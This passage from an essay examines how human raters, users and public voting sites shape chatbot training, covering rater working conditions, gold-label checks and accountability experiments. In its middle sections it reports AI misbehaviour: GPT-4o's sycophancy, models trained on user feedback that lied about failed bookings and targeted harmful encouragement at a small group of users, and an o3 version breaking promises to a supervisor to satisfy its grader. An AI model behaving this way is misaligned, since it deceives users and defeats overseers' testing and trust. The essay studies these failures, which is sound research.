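Many raters also have a time limit. In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, another vendor, described getting five minutes' pay for checking a video that could last three hours. On some Outlier projects, a task that took more than an hour expired and the worker earned nothing for it.

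More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the time limit. This could affect the ratings even if everyone who completes a task is honest. If careful raters skip the longest answers, people willing to skim them will supply more of the ratings.

In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces a Guardian article by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. Some gave their names, which makes their accounts easier to check than those of the contractors in 404 Media's reporting. One anonymous rater said her time limit for reading, checking and rating answers of about 500 words each had fallen from 30 minutes to 15.

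Suppose two such answers took her four minutes to read and made 20 factual claims between them. Under the old limit, she could spend 78 seconds checking each claim. Under the new one, she would have 33 seconds, less than half as long, because reading would still take four minutes.

Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, told Bansal that her managers at first said not to worry about time. Within days they were asking why she took so long, and a supervisor later told her to "just get the numbers done". One day she had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. In December 2024 Google had stopped letting contractors skip Gemini prompts outside their expertise, and instead required them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

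In an interview that AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote, Andrew Lauzon, another GlobalLogic rater, said that when raters didn't know something, managers told them to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research, which would have taken longer. OpenAI's contractors could lose their jobs for something similar. If Lauzon is right, a rater might check a false statement by asking the same model that made it.

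GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google told the Guardian that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If Google's statement is accurate, a rushed rating does not directly make a chatbot worse, but it could still do so indirectly. For instance, if a company uses ratings to decide which version of a model to release, they can affect users without becoming training data.

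Complaints about pressure date back to at least 2023 and come from more than one vendor. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, quoted a contractor who said people were "scared, stressed, underpaid". Luciana (2026), in *This is Capitalism*, drew on personal experience and interviews with colleagues to describe "impossible productivity targets" for outsourced workers on Apple's data in Spain. Both accounts come from unhappy workers, but they worked for different companies in different countries, so a single bad manager can't explain the pattern.

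### Guessing what the checker wants

Vendors check accuracy as well as speed. A Telus worker told the union's researchers that his employer scored workers every week on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker said managers expected 97% accuracy, although the guidelines didn't cover the wide range of answers raters had to judge.

Gold labels are good at catching raters who don't read, but they can also penalise careful raters who disagree with the designers. For example, if raters have to match at least 15 of 20 gold labels, each a choice between two answers, a careful rater who disagrees with six of them will fail.

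| Rater | Chance of matching each gold label | Chance of passing the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 2% |
| Reads carefully but often disagrees with the designers | 70% | 42% |
| Reads carefully and usually agrees with the designers | 85% | 93% |
| Ignores their own opinion and predicts the designers' | 95% | More than 99% |

The safest strategy for raters is to predict what the designers want. Raters usually can't tell which tasks are tests, so they have a reason to do this on every task. Even if only one task in twenty has a gold label, it can influence their answers on the other nineteen.

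This is harmless, and even useful, when the company wants raters to extend its own judgment, but it defeats the purpose when the company wants to know what raters themselves think. A devout rater who finds the reply about miracles insulting might call it acceptable after inferring from earlier marks that the designers would, and the company would then get a guess about its own opinion instead of the rater's.

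Time pressure makes guessing more attractive. Suppose a rater earns $5 per task. Reading carefully takes 12 minutes, while choosing the longer answer with more sources takes 4. The careful rater earns $25 an hour and the quick one $75. If the gold labels mostly cover easy cases in which the longer answer really is better, both raters will pass the check, but the quick one will also choose long answers in harder cases, where they may be worse. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to favour length.

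Honest disagreement may cost raters even more when an employer can refuse to pay them. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, reports that Chinese platforms often pay for data work only after confirming it meets preset standards, whereas US crowdsourcing platforms generally pay when workers submit it.

Other raters can exert the same pressure as a gold label. At GlobalLogic, several people rated the same answers, and those who disagreed met to settle the difference. One rater told Bansal that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, whom she also interviewed, said people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway such decisions. Researchers think working together can improve accuracy, since one rater may point out an error the other missed. But if the company keeps only the final ratings, its records will overstate how much the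 raters agreed and omit the dissenting view.

The workers' accounts make these incentives plausible but don't measure how much they change ratings. A company could measure the effect by giving some raters a batch with no time limit or accuracy score and comparing their choices with those of similar raters working under the usual rules.

### Answering to the employer

These accounts suggest that paid raters are accountable to their employers but not to the people their ratings affect. The German development agency GIZ (2026) describes systems that track data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time. Vendors can suspend or dismiss workers whose results look wrong, often without giving a reason or a good opportunity to reply. Even this accountability therefore consists mostly of consequences, without the explanation and questioning that Bovens also includes in the term.

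Expertise doesn't seem to give raters much more security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, programmers, investment bankers and journalists who train AI through companies such as Mercor and Surge, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour, but it calls even the most elite of them expendable. By contrast, Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) quotes a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. An expert with another career can more easily afford to quit after an unfair mark, but being able to quit doesn't give them a way to contest it.

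Raters also tend to know little about the effects of their work. Some don't know whose product they are improving. One worker in the union's survey had labelled satellite images without learning what they were for. The GlobalLogic raters knew they worked on Google's products, and Project Lily's contractors knew they were rating ChatGPT, but a company's name doesn't tell raters how their work will be used. "We had no idea where it was going," one GlobalLogic rater said. Without that information, raters can't judge whether a mistake might mislead millions of people or only lower a score in an internal test.

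Confidentiality agreements make it harder for raters to raise concerns in public, and according to GIZ they routinely prevent workers from reporting harm or seeking redress. Raters who speak up may also fear for their jobs. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that hundreds of people who worked on Google's AI lost their jobs in August 2025 during a dispute over conditions. The timing doesn't prove retaliation, since GlobalLogic had been cutting staff since the start of the year, but the job losses could still discourage others from complaining.

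Some raters feel responsible to users anyway. When Jackson-Artis was entering the details about chemotherapy, she pictured someone who had just learned they had bladder cancer searching for the information she was editing. That patient had no way to question her about the chemotherapy details, though her supervisor could question her about her speed.

Workers are trying to gain more power over their employers. In 2024, contractors who write Google's help pages for the consultancy Accenture negotiated a contract that bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports on Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect data workers around the world and support them in labour disputes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also want fair, independent and quick appeals against suspensions. Some workers may already have a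 legal right to such appeals.

Better appeals could also improve the ratings, because raters who can contest a bad mark risk less when they disagree with a gold label. Appeals would not give chatbot users a way to question the ratings, and a rater who wanted to answer a user's complaint would still need the company's permission to discuss the work.

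## When a chatbot's own users are the raters

People who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer have no contract, instructions or supervisor. They are much like passengers rating a driver, except that the company can use their clicks to change how the chatbot answers everyone else. In April 2025 OpenAI gave such clicks a new role in training ChatGPT and withdrew the resulting model within days.

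### The GPT-4o update

The model was an update to GPT-4o, and its fault was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

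A new signal can change a model's behaviour even if the old ones stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.8. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.54 to 0.48. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.52 to 0.51. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

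Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

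Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. A release test that relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was unlikely to catch a fault that such ratings had reinforced during training.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

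OpenAI knew what it had changed and that the new model was more sycophantic, but it did not establish that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had caused the problem. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI had been more confident in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, which said that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the ratings by training two versions of the model that differed only in whether they used them, but neither account mentions such a comparison.

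OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block the release of models with behaviour or personality problems, even if users liked them. It also said it would take testers' impressions more seriously, offer some users early trials, announce subtle changes and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. By 2026 it was paying contractors to train ChatGPT to flatter people less.

### Why a thumb rewards pleasing answers

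Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to send her sister an angry message. One possible reply says she has every right to be angry. Another says her sister may have a point and suggests waiting a day. The first reply feels better, so it is more likely to get a thumbs-up. If the message starts a feud, the sister suffers much of the harm but can't rate the reply. The woman may regret the message a week later, after the company has recorded her approval.

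A user can't see how other users rate replies. Thousands of people may each reward one comforting reply and together produce a chatbot that takes everyone's side in every quarrel, a result none of them chose or could have foreseen.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings worked well for the home-services platform because they made customers consider whether a job was good or bad. They work less well when users can't tell a good answer from a pleasant one, or when the harm comes later.

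### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, made a kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts. They work at Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, treating every reply without a heart as a negative example, so users who never clicked anything influenced it too.

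They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much this reward counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They assigned real users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 0.72% |
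| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot said "bye" more often because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and it did so repeatedly when one user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

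Rewarding hearts also discouraged refusals. People rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell in both versions.

Because the researchers assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that rewarding users' reactions changes how a chatbot behaves. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' choices. Part of the drop may only mean that users and annotators want different things. Han and colleagues argue that companies should care more about what users want, but it is hard to believe that users wanted the repeated goodbyes.

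The experiment didn't measure sycophancy, although replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The results make OpenAI's suspicion about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more plausible, but they don't show what happened to GPT-4o.

### Learning which users to mislead

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, warned of worse effects. They trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful,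 such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to give it.

The researchers then changed the second scenario so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A company could easily miss this in testing. If it chose 50 testers at random from such a population, there would be a 36% chance that none belonged to the 2%. In a larger test, the good advice given to the other 98% would dominate the average.

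The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised might not catch this behaviour either.

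Paid raters are somewhat safer from such targeting. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot can use that information to tailor its flattery as well as its help.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Their experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but they don't measure how many real users do this.

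### Learning to please the grader

A chatbot can learn to flatter people without believing that anything is scoring it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the more general tendency of a model to act on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

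They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that required a certain tool, but had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
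|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have broken its promise more often in the last column, where the leaders wanted the task finished, but the late version broke it less often. The pattern also appeared with trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or leaders, while its preference between users and leaders changed much less. The increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks.

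The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, so the study isn't evidence that human ratings make models seek approval, or that thumbs would. It is still relevant to human raters because a reward model trained on their choices is also a grader. A model that had learned to serve such a grader might look for the raters' blind spots, whereas Meta's chatbot seems to have found "bye" by accident. More careful raters would leave fewer blind spots, but they wouldn't necessarily remove the model's tendency to serve the grader. A model that is honest only because it believes the grader rewards honesty may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is grading it.

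### Who votes on public comparison sites

Users also rate chatbots on public sites such as Arena, where their votes produce both a ranking and training data. Users don't learn which chatbots they are comparing until they vote.

Little is known about these voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. The records identified voters only by scrambled codes based on their network addresses, and several people can share a code. The most active 1% of codes accounted for 22% of the votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which describes the site's votes from mid-2025, reports that slightly more than half the prompts were in English and about a quarter involved coding, but it doesn't give the voters' ages, nationalities or occupations.

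Raters' ages, at least, might affect the rankings. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. Many of the models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in taste could move them several places. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants and so has an interest in finding fault with anonymous volunteers.

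### What style wins

Voters respond to how an answer looks and sounds. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that adjusting for length and formatting changed Arena's ranking. A later analysis by Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some people ask chatbots to insult them for fun.

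In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, one with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 53% of the time, and one with a more varied vocabulary about 54%. Such small advantages add up over many votes. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places, and one of OpenAI's open models fell 48.

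Voters who favor bold text or longer answers may have good reasons, since bold text can make an answer easier to use and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of ability, and recommend publishing both rankings.

Developers can exploit these tastes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that reached second place on Arena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled this version experimental, but that many people assumed it was the public release. The public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena then changed its rules.

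### How far companies and voters can sway a ranking

A company can also improve its rank by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 models on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that companies could keep disappointing scores secret. If 27 models were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

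Companies whose models appear more often also collect more votes and prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they have a stake in the criticism.

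Dishonest voters could distort the ranking too. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, in which a few hundred manipulated votes raised a model's rank. The researchers tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. They didn't show that anyone had rigged the real ranking. But anonymity makes rigging harder to detect, because the site can't easily tell whether a set of votes came from many people or from one.

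### Voters who become harder to please

Even honest voters change their standards. Chen and colleagues studied Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same while newer ones improved. Voters can say that both answers are bad, and for any given pair, the share who did so rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Votes from the same network address became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

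This is a particular problem for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users judge a single answer against what they have come to expect. A chatbot that never changed could get more thumbs-down each month, and a company that pooled several years of ratings might train its model on data in which the same answer is rated good in old records and bad in new ones. An A/B test avoids this problem because both groups of users rate at the same time, but they may prefer the version that flatters them, as OpenAI discovered.

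## Experiments that make raters explain or defend their judgments

Arena voters and users who click a thumbs-up never have to explain their ratings. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people judge better when they have to explain themselves, and found that they do only under narrow conditions. Critics of anonymous rating often assume a more general benefit.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the early research on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They also asked whether it changes what people think or only what they say they think. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said it helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to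 justify something they have already said or done. Under other conditions accountability can do harm, and Hall (2015) cites studies linking it to more stereotyping of older people and to flawed performance evaluations.

### How the audience changes people's answers

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and affirmative action quotas. They promised one group complete anonymity and told the rest that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of these people learned nothing about the partner, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

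Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and half did so afterwards. Trained scorers then rated how complex the thoughts were, from 1 to 7. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric would score 1, while someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person would score 3. In the table, opinions run from 1 (most conservative) to 7 (most liberal).

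| Audience | Complexity: thoughts first | Complexity: opinion first | Opinion: thoughts first | Opinion: opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who thought before giving an opinion and didn't know their partner's views had the most complex thoughts, probably because they were preparing for objections from any side. People who thought before giving an opinion and knew their partner's views shifted their own views towards their partner's. Those who had already given an opinion didn't shift, but they thought in simpler terms than the anonymous group, apparently because they were busy defending themselves.

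The people who moved toward their partner's position may have been sincere. If they had only wanted to please, they could have done so without thinking first. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that they imagined their partner's point of view and partly adopted it. A rater might come to share a checker's standards in the same way.

The experiment measured complexity, not accuracy, and answers about the death penalty could not be marked right or wrong. The effect was also modest, since even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2 for complexity.

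### Later experiments

More recent studies have often found no benefit. Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022), in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, had 6,292 people accept or reject applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each of the 64 applications included grades, an interview score and a photograph. Participants tended to be more lenient towards good-looking applicants.

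Before they began, some participants read a warning that researchers would review their performance for errors. The warning changed neither their bias nor their accuracy. Making people wait four seconds before answering raised accuracy from 67.5% to 69.4% in one experiment and from 66.3% to 69.1% in another. The delay didn't make them less lenient towards attractive applicants, but planning to ignore the applicant's face did. When Axt and colleagues asked other people to predict the results, almost half expected the warning to work, and at most 36% expected the delay to work.

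When vendors check for errors, they give their raters a similar warning. Many also set time limits, which encourage raters to work faster, while the delay slows them down. A four-second wait would add at most about four minutes over 64 judgments.

In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) studied people's tendency to judge wrongdoing less harshly when it benefits them. In one experiment, 967 people did a typing task for a bonus, and a fictitious "decider" then chose how much of it they would lose. Participants gave the decider a higher moral rating for unfairly favouring them (4.33 out of 7) than for fairly favouring someone else (4.13). Telling them they would have to justify their ratings in writing didn't significantly reduce this bias. In another experiment, 644 people judged characters who cheated in exams or took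 bribes, and expecting a recorded interview made no difference either.

These were fairly weak tests of accountability. Even participants who were told nothing about an interview leaned towards expecting to explain themselves, averaging 4.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.50 for those told about one. In Bovens's terms, participants expected to explain themselves but faced no consequences for a poor explanation. Lu and colleagues suspect that people who feel anonymous online, and whose pay is safe, may not take a demand to explain themselves seriously.

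At least one earlier finding that accountability helps has failed to replicate. A 2009 study found that accountability reduces loss aversion, an irrational tendency to avoid losses. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) ran three experiments on this question in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* The third closely copied the 2009 study with almost twice as many people and still found no effect.

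It may also matter whether people have to explain how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or answer for how well it turned out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory research has tended to favour process accountability. But *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), which pooled nine experiments, found no overall difference. Process accountability did better on simple tasks and outcome accountability on complex ones. But the results varied widely, and the published list of experiments seems to contain mistakes, including a group with no participants.

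Many ratings can't be checked against an outcome. A forecaster eventually learns whether it rained, but nobody will ever learn whether the blunt reply about miracles was really better than a polite one, so the rater can only explain how they chose.

### Who the rater expects to answer to

Raters scored against gold labels gradually learn what the checkers think, which puts them close to the conditions under which people conform. Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory experiments on process accountability hid the evaluators' standards, whereas workplaces usually have known rules. They warn that accountability under known rules may lead people to copy bad practices.

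*Do the Right Thing* provides some evidence of this among professionals. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

None of these experiments used gold labels, so their effect on raters is an inference.

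A company that wants independent judgments could tell raters in advance that a reviewer will discuss a few of their randomly chosen judgments with them. The reviewer would hide their own opinion and assess the rater's reasoning rather than whether the two agreed. The reviewer's tone would matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify" or "defend" their views with asking them to help someone understand why they see things as they do. Two ten-minute conversations would take about 4% of a rater's eight-hour day, plus the reviewer's time.

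Raters wouldn't necessarily make better judgments if they answered to the people affected. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of workplace performance ratings, in which the effect of accountability depended partly on whether raters answered to a superior or to the person they had rated. The person being rated usually has an obvious preference and is therefore easy to please. This may be one reason freelancers' public ratings on oDesk seemed less honest than the private ones. Similarly, a rater who expected to meet a chatbot's user might choose the flattering answer. A panel of users with different opinions would be harder to flatter.

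### Arguing over disputed answers

Raters' reasons can also help other raters. Xu and Jurgens note that majority voting can fail when experts are outnumbered. Suppose two of five raters know that a medicine is dangerous during pregnancy, and the other three approve an answer recommending it. The answer would win a majority vote, but the two might persuade the others if they could explain their reasons.

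Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) built Cicero, a system that pairs crowdworkers who disagree and has them argue in a live text chat. In one task, workers decided what a sentence revealed about someone, such as whether that person had lived in a certain place. Arguing raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for an earlier system with more limited interaction. In a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

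Such arguments take time, and both workers have to be online at once. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers, each spending a minute per pair, for a total of 2,000 minutes. If they disagree on 27% of the pairs, roughly as often as InstructGPT's raters did, and argue for five minutes about each, the arguments add 2,700 minutes of paid work. A company could save money by using arguments only for subjects where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

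Cicero's tasks had right answers, so the researchers could tell when an argument had helped, but with value judgments they could see only that people had changed their minds. If six of ten raters find the miracles reply offensive before a discussion and nine do afterwards, the three who switched may have noticed an insult they had missed, or they may have given in to someone more confident, as one GlobalLogic rater described.

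A company could record each rater's judgment before and after the discussion, then ask again privately a week later. Raters would probably keep their new answer if the discussion had persuaded them and return to their first if they had only given in. Even a lasting change wouldn't show that the new opinion was better. If a rater had no opinion to begin with, the discussion may have created the one the company records.

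### Asking raters how their lives affect their judgments

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested "reflexive annotating" in *Label from Somewhere*, in which raters consider how their background and experiences affect a judgment. They recruited 30 crowdworkers through Prolific and interviewed five of them afterwards.

The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each one to a part of their identity and explained the connection.

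Some workers noticed things they had missed. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", but then realised that requiring native English speakers could exclude fluent non-native speakers. Others admitted that they knew little about disability or the experiences of ethnic minorities. The explanations also showed why people disagreed. The beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made one woman feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

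The work could be upsetting. One man said remembering his childhood made him emotional, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing intimate details until she learned Prolific wouldn't pass them on. Anonymity made it easier for the man to talk about his past, so a company that wants honest reasons may need to keep raters' names private.

Some workers wrote almost nothing. One explanation was just the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a choice not to invest more effort or emotion, but workers may have had other reasons. One interviewee had left out her opinion of a passage because she thought it was obvious. The categories could also mislead. One worker labelled a passage "gender" but wrote mainly about people on low incomes.

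The task took 32 minutes on average. At £9 an hour, that is £4.80 per person, or £2.40 per text. This is far too expensive for most of the thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model, but a company could use the method on a small sample to find out what it had left out of its instructions.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that reflection improved anyone's judgment. The researchers also filled both texts with cues about fairness, which made problems easier to find than in an ordinary chatbot answer. They didn't train a model on the results.

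### Choosing whose judgments count

In jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, the explanation comes from the designer instead of the rater. The designer has to state which people should decide a question, and in what proportions. A jury judging online abuse might include more women and Black people, who are often targeted.

The jurors are simulated. According to Xu and Jurgens, the model predicts how each person would vote by combining information about the text, the individual rater and the rater's demographic group. It then assembles a jury with the mix the designer asked for. In a study by Gordon and colleagues, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

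Suppose that 70% of devout raters and 30% of secular raters would call the miracles reply offensive. A jury of three devout and nine secular members would cast about five votes against the reply on average, while a jury of nine devout and three secular members would cast about seven. That difference is often enough to reverse the verdict. With ordinary majority voting, the company determines the proportion of devout and secular raters when it recruits them.

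Later methods have extended the idea. Xu and Jurgens describe one that generates a small adjustment to the model for each rater, which makes it practical to represent more people. Others predict the spread of opinions across a whole population. But Xu and Jurgens found that research in this area mostly measures differences between groups without settling what would be fair, so a designer still has to defend the choice of jury.

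The simulated jurors in jury learning don't hear arguments and can't defend their judgments, and the real people they represent may never learn how the model "voted" for them. The model's predictions may also be wrong, especially for people who disagree with most of their group. So although jury learning makes it easier to question the company, it doesn't give anyone a way to question the raters.

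### The missing experiment

None of these studies both varied whether raters had to answer to the people their judgments affect and tested a model trained on the ratings. A developer could do this by randomly assigning raters to four groups and giving every group the same pairs of chatbot answers.

| Group | What the raters expect |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nobody will ask about their choices |
| Private reasons | They must write a reason before each choice, but nobody will read it |
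| Answerable to the employer | They must write a reason, and the vendor will check their choices against gold labels |
| Answerable to users | They must write a reason, and will discuss some choices with users whose views they don't know |

The private-reasons group would show whether any improvement came simply from stopping to think. The developer would then train several copies of the same chatbot on each group's ratings, because training runs can differ by chance.

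Factual questions would show which chatbots had become more accurate. For questions of value, the developer could ask people from the affected groups to judge the replies, without telling them which raters had trained which chatbot. It would also need to test for flattery, in case the raters had learned to please the users they expected to meet. Even if all the chatbots performed equally well, the developer might owe those users an explanation, because the argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on accuracy.

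Comparing the ratings alone would not be enough, because reinforcement learning can magnify a change in them that is too small to notice, whether the change favors better answers or what the users wanted to hear.

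## Where a rating can be appealed, and where it cannot

Even careful raters make mistakes, and the people harmed need a way to get those mistakes corrected. EU law and some local laws now require companies to give platform workers and people who post online a way to appeal. The table compares these appeal routes with what crowdworkers and chatbot users have.

| Route | Who may complain | About what | To whom | Possible result |
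|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through a platform | A decision that software made or supported | The platform | A written reply, then correction or compensation |
| EU data protection law | People seriously affected by a fully automated decision | The decision, or missing information about it | The company, a regulator or a court | Human review, disclosure or a fine |
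| Seattle's deactivation ordinance | Many gig workers in the city | Losing access to an app | The company first | A written reply, and perhaps a restored account |
| EU Digital Services Act | People whose posts a platform restricts, or who reported a post | The platform's decision about the post | The platform, then an independent body | A restored post |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | Crowdworkers whose work a client rejected | The rejection | The client | Payment, if the client agrees |
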